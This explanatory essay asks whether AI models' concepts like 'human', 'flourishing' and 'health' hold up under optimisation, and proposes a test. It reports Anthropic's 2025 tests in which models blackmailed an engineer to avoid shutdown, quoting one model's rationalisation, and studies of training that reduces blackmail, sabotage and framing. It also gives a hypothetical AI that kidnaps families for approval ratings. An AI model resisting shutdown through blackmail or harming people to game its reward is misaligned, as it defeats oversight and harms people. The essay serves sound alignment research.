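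The researchers then asked 100 people to make the same judgements. In the hardest scenario 70% were right, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's answers about preferences correlated at 0.970 with those of the program that considered the walker's concepts, and at 0.757 with those of the other program. Each correlation compares only four scenarios, so the difference between them means little, and the confident error in the hardest scenario is more informative.

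Rane and colleagues also show that the loss from this error has an upper limit proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight that a planner gives to each step relative to the one before. This factor is 90 when γ = 0.9 and 9,900 when γ = 0.99, so the possible loss grows quickly as the planner looks further ahead. A strong optimiser would see many options that people have no concept of, and it could mistake their ignorance for a preference. The stroke patient's family, for example, never asked for new brain tissue, perhaps because they did not know that anyone could grow it.

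Whether a model recognises something also depends on how it is described. Claude Fable 5, for example, mistook Armstrong's plucked chicken for a human. The commenter who objected to that test estimated that the phrase "a featherless biped" gives a model about 83 bits of information. By the same estimate, a thousand *tokens* (words or pieces of words) contain 17,000 bits, and someone who sees the bird gets far more than that.

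Armstrong agrees that a system trained to describe scenes could solve this case. He expects it to fail on others, and cites self-driving cars, which he says still need human oversight because they can't handle new situations consistently. He acknowledges that the same evidence can be cited by people who think the systems' skills keep improving and by people who think the fixes never address the underlying fault.

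Even if the test is weak evidence about the model's concept of a human, descriptions matter in practice, because a system that acts for people will often rely on a description from someone with a stake in its verdict. Armstrong notes that a loving relationship can sound like slavery if the description leaves out the central facts. A fairer test would let the model ask questions and count how often it asked the one whose answer revealed the chicken.

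### Verdicts on cases that nobody has met

Barnett relied on his experience of using GPT-4 and didn't measure how often its verdicts matched people's. Measuring this would require really new cases, which are hard to find. Byrnes acknowledges that language models do fine when asked whether a science-fiction scenario is an example of human flourishing. But he says such scenarios aren't out of distribution, because the internet is full of science fiction and readers' reactions to it. He gives the example of an ancient Egyptian, for whom today's world would be out of distribution.

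People may not do well in such cases either. One commenter said our morality would probably look bad to the Egyptian, since we don't worship Ra. Another guessed that, after a day's reflection, Byrnes's view of how the world should go would be closer to Claude 4 Opus's than to most people's. Nobody has tested this guess. If it is true, a model could agree with one group's verdicts but not another's, so researchers would have to specify whose verdicts they were using.

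Byrnes also suggests that an illusion makes us too optimistic about how easily concepts extend to new cases. To people, "human flourishing" means nearly the same as "good". When they ask whether a strange way of life counts as flourishing, they imagine it from several angles and notice how they feel about it, using all their moral reasoning. The word therefore seems to extend easily to any case. But a machine may have learned "flourishing" as a set of associations, with no human feelings to consult when the associations conflict.

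A commenter answered that Claude Opus already seems to reason through unfamiliar cases using moral intuitions, which it could have acquired from human discussion and from later training. Byrnes thinks today's models are basically fine because they learned by imitating people. He worries that *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, could come to influence their successors more than imitation does, and he expects the most powerful systems not to imitate people at all.

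### Acting on the verdict

A model can apply a concept correctly and still act against it. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models played an assistant at a fictional company and sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. One model wrote in its reasoning that its plan was an ethical grey area that "could be considered blackmail". It then argued that the stakes were high because a shutdown would stop it from serving its main goal.

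Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways to correct this behaviour. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar tests | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
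| The same kind of examples, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the advice conversations, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives an opinion, yet the model behaved better when it had to act for itself. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants its models to have. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

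Training on cases close to the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than later models. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, which reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In their experiments on smaller models, the improvement from this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning.

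The good behaviour partly depended on the character the model was playing. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had another name. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. So a model may know a concept well but apply it less reliably outside the role in which it learned to apply it. Kutasov and colleagues tested a limited set of situations and say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in others.

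Examples of good behaviour also don't fully determine what a model learns from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same training in how to behave. The models could still end up with different values. This resembles Armstrong's example of an AI that can't tell whether it is rewarded for clicks or for smiles, except that here the earlier documents determined which values the model learned.

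Training text could also do harm, for example if stories about rogue machines teach a model to behave like them. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, and OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) examines it. *Midtraining* is a stage between pretraining and the later training that shapes behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested several kinds of encouraging text at this stage, including stories about virtuous AIs and documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. This text worked slightly better on models whose earlier training data contained no discussion of AI.

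Tests that used OpenAI's later training methods had mixed results, according to an online summary. Midtraining on documents about alignment improved behaviour in chats, especially early in reinforcement learning, and in some tasks that the documents had targeted. It didn't broadly improve results on tests of whether models scheme against their users. In most settings, extra documents about misaligned AIs helped as much as extra documents about aligned ones. The summary suggests that both kinds mainly made the relevant concepts more prominent in the model. If so, the documents mostly helped the model recognise the concepts, and something else had to motivate it to act on them.

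Reinforcement learning may be able to teach models to carry human concepts into new situations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic situations. They report that the models behaved better on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and that the gains persisted when people tried to undo them. This is encouraging evidence about how models act in new settings, though it comes from OpenAI's tests of its own methods.

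Training a model on one value can also change its other values in ways people wouldn't expect. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. To study such effects, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate copies of four base models on 49 of them, one value per copy. One method used 4,000 pairs of answers for each value and taught the model to prefer the answer that better fitted the value. The other taught the model to imitate answers that fitted the value.

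They then tested each copy on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Let *a* be the original model's score for following a value, from 0 to 1, and *a*′ the trained copy's score. If *a*′ is at least *a*, the effect of training is (*a*′ − *a*)/(1 − *a*), and otherwise it is (*a*′ − *a*)/*a*. Suppose the original model scores 0.6 for kindness. If training in frankness lowers this to 0.45, the effect is −0.15/0.6 = −0.25. If it raises the score to 0.8, the effect is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

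Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects before training from how similar the values were. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had a correlation of only 0.05 with the real effects. Similarity between the network's internal activity as it applied each value had a correlation of 0.45, which explains about a fifth of the variation in how the effects rank (0.45² ≈ 0.20). The highest correlation any such measure of similarity could have achieved was about 0.89.

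The result for descriptions may understate how well they predict, because a small language model compared them and a person reading them might do better. Still, a developer who trains a model to be honest can't safely assume that its other values will change as the meaning of "honesty" suggests. The similarities between values were much the same across base models, with an average correlation of 0.84. This fits the evidence that networks form similar representations, but it doesn't show that people group values the same way. Another language model decided which actions fitted which values, so the experiment didn't compare the models' choices with human judgements.

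### The most face-like picture

Soares answered Grace's argument about faces by saying that we should ask the network for "the faciest possible thing". One commenter took this to mean the most probable picture. Some face generators turn a list of random numbers into a face, and setting each number to zero, its most probable value, produces a normal face.

Others thought Soares meant the picture with the highest score from a network that judges whether something is a face. Early attempts to maximise such scores produced nightmarish pictures. One participant compared this with writing. The most probable essay is a single word, or one word repeated if we correct for length, and neither is worth reading. To write a very good essay, a system needs to recognise quality even in essays unlike any it has seen.

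A defender of Grace's argument replied that image generators combine a model of what pictures normally look like with a score for how well a picture fits the request. A planner could do the same with a model of realistic futures. The participant who had raised the essay objected that this method sacrifices some quality for typicality, and that little quality is lost with faces because they are common in the data. He predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would struggle to produce a good face, however strongly the score guided it. If the best futures would look strange to us, a planner that stays close to familiar ones may never find them.

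The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. Face generators are good evidence that a network can learn a complicated concept without leaving out anything important, but they don't show that the network's score stays accurate at its maximum. Carlsmith points out that image classifiers are reliable enough for practical use even though people can fool them with specially altered pictures. That is reassuring when the pictures come from an ordinary camera, but a strong optimiser would make the pictures itself and would tend to make whichever ones scored best.

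Search exploits errors in a fixed concept. Training can also change the concept itself, or how much weight the system gives it. Byrnes discussed this in 2025, in an argument about future AIs that learn somewhat like a brain. A reward function scores what such an AI does, and a learning process gradually reshapes its desires to match. If this process continues too long, the desires also come to match errors in the reward function. For example, an AI whose reward includes human approval might kidnap people's families to get better ratings.

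An obvious remedy is to stop reshaping the desires at some point. People sometimes do this themselves, for example by never trying cigarettes so that they won't come to want them. Byrnes also thinks human compassion works partly this way. He suggests that the brain learns what other people feel when they are present and stops revising what it learned when they are absent, so we don't unlearn compassion just because we could harm a distant stranger without being caught.

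Stopping early has its own dangers. The AI's final desires depend on what it happened to learn first, and they still refer to concepts like "flourishing", whose associations shift as it learns more. Byrnes imagines an AI that could persuade an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up his faith. Only some of what we mean by helping him favours this. In a stranger version of that situation, an AI might choose almost at random, do nothing, or form new concepts that it doesn't care about. Byrnes expects such failures to be blatant, but admits this is more an impression than an argument. Others expect a slow drift, or a future that is good but worse than it could have been.

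He offers no solution. Current language models differ from the AIs he describes, but their developers face a similar choice. More reinforcement learning may turn a concept into a dependable motive, as OpenAI reports, or it may teach the model the errors in its reward.

### What a direct test would look like

To test robustness directly, researchers could check a model's concept against people's verdicts, optimise against the concept, and then check it again. For the concept of health, they could adapt the experiment with panels of doctors, patients and relatives that would show whether high scores lead to unsettled cases. The new version would have four steps:

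1. Writers describe several hundred medical outcomes produced by invented treatments that don't resemble anything in fiction. They do this after the model's training has ended. The panels judge each patient twice, as before, but the researchers keep only the cases on which at least 90% of the panel agree both times.
2. The model judges these cases without seeing the panels' answers.
3. Another system searches for the outcomes that the model rates as healthiest, and new panels judge the results.
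4. The researchers train a copy of the model to propose outcomes that the original rates highly, and the copy then judges the cases from the first step.

The model would label nearly every outcome in the third step healthy, so those outcomes should be compared with the cases it labelled healthy in the second. Suppose it labelled 300 patients healthy in the second step and the panels agreed with it on 285 of them, or 95%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the panels also agreed with it on roughly 95% of the outcomes found by searching, the model's concept would still match the human one about as well under that amount of optimisation. If they agreed on only 60% and firmly rejected the rest, the model's concept would have failed in cases where the human one was still clear. The fourth step would show whether training had changed the concept itself.

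The researchers would again need a comparison set of equally strange outcomes, in case the model was simply worse at strange cases. They should also report how many outcomes they discarded because the panels disagreed, since few would be left to score if that happened with most of them. They could then test whether the model acts on its own verdicts by having it treat patients in a simulated ward that earns more for low pain scores.

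A model could pass all of this and still not help the stroke patient's family, because the panel wouldn't agree about her and her case would be dropped at the first step.
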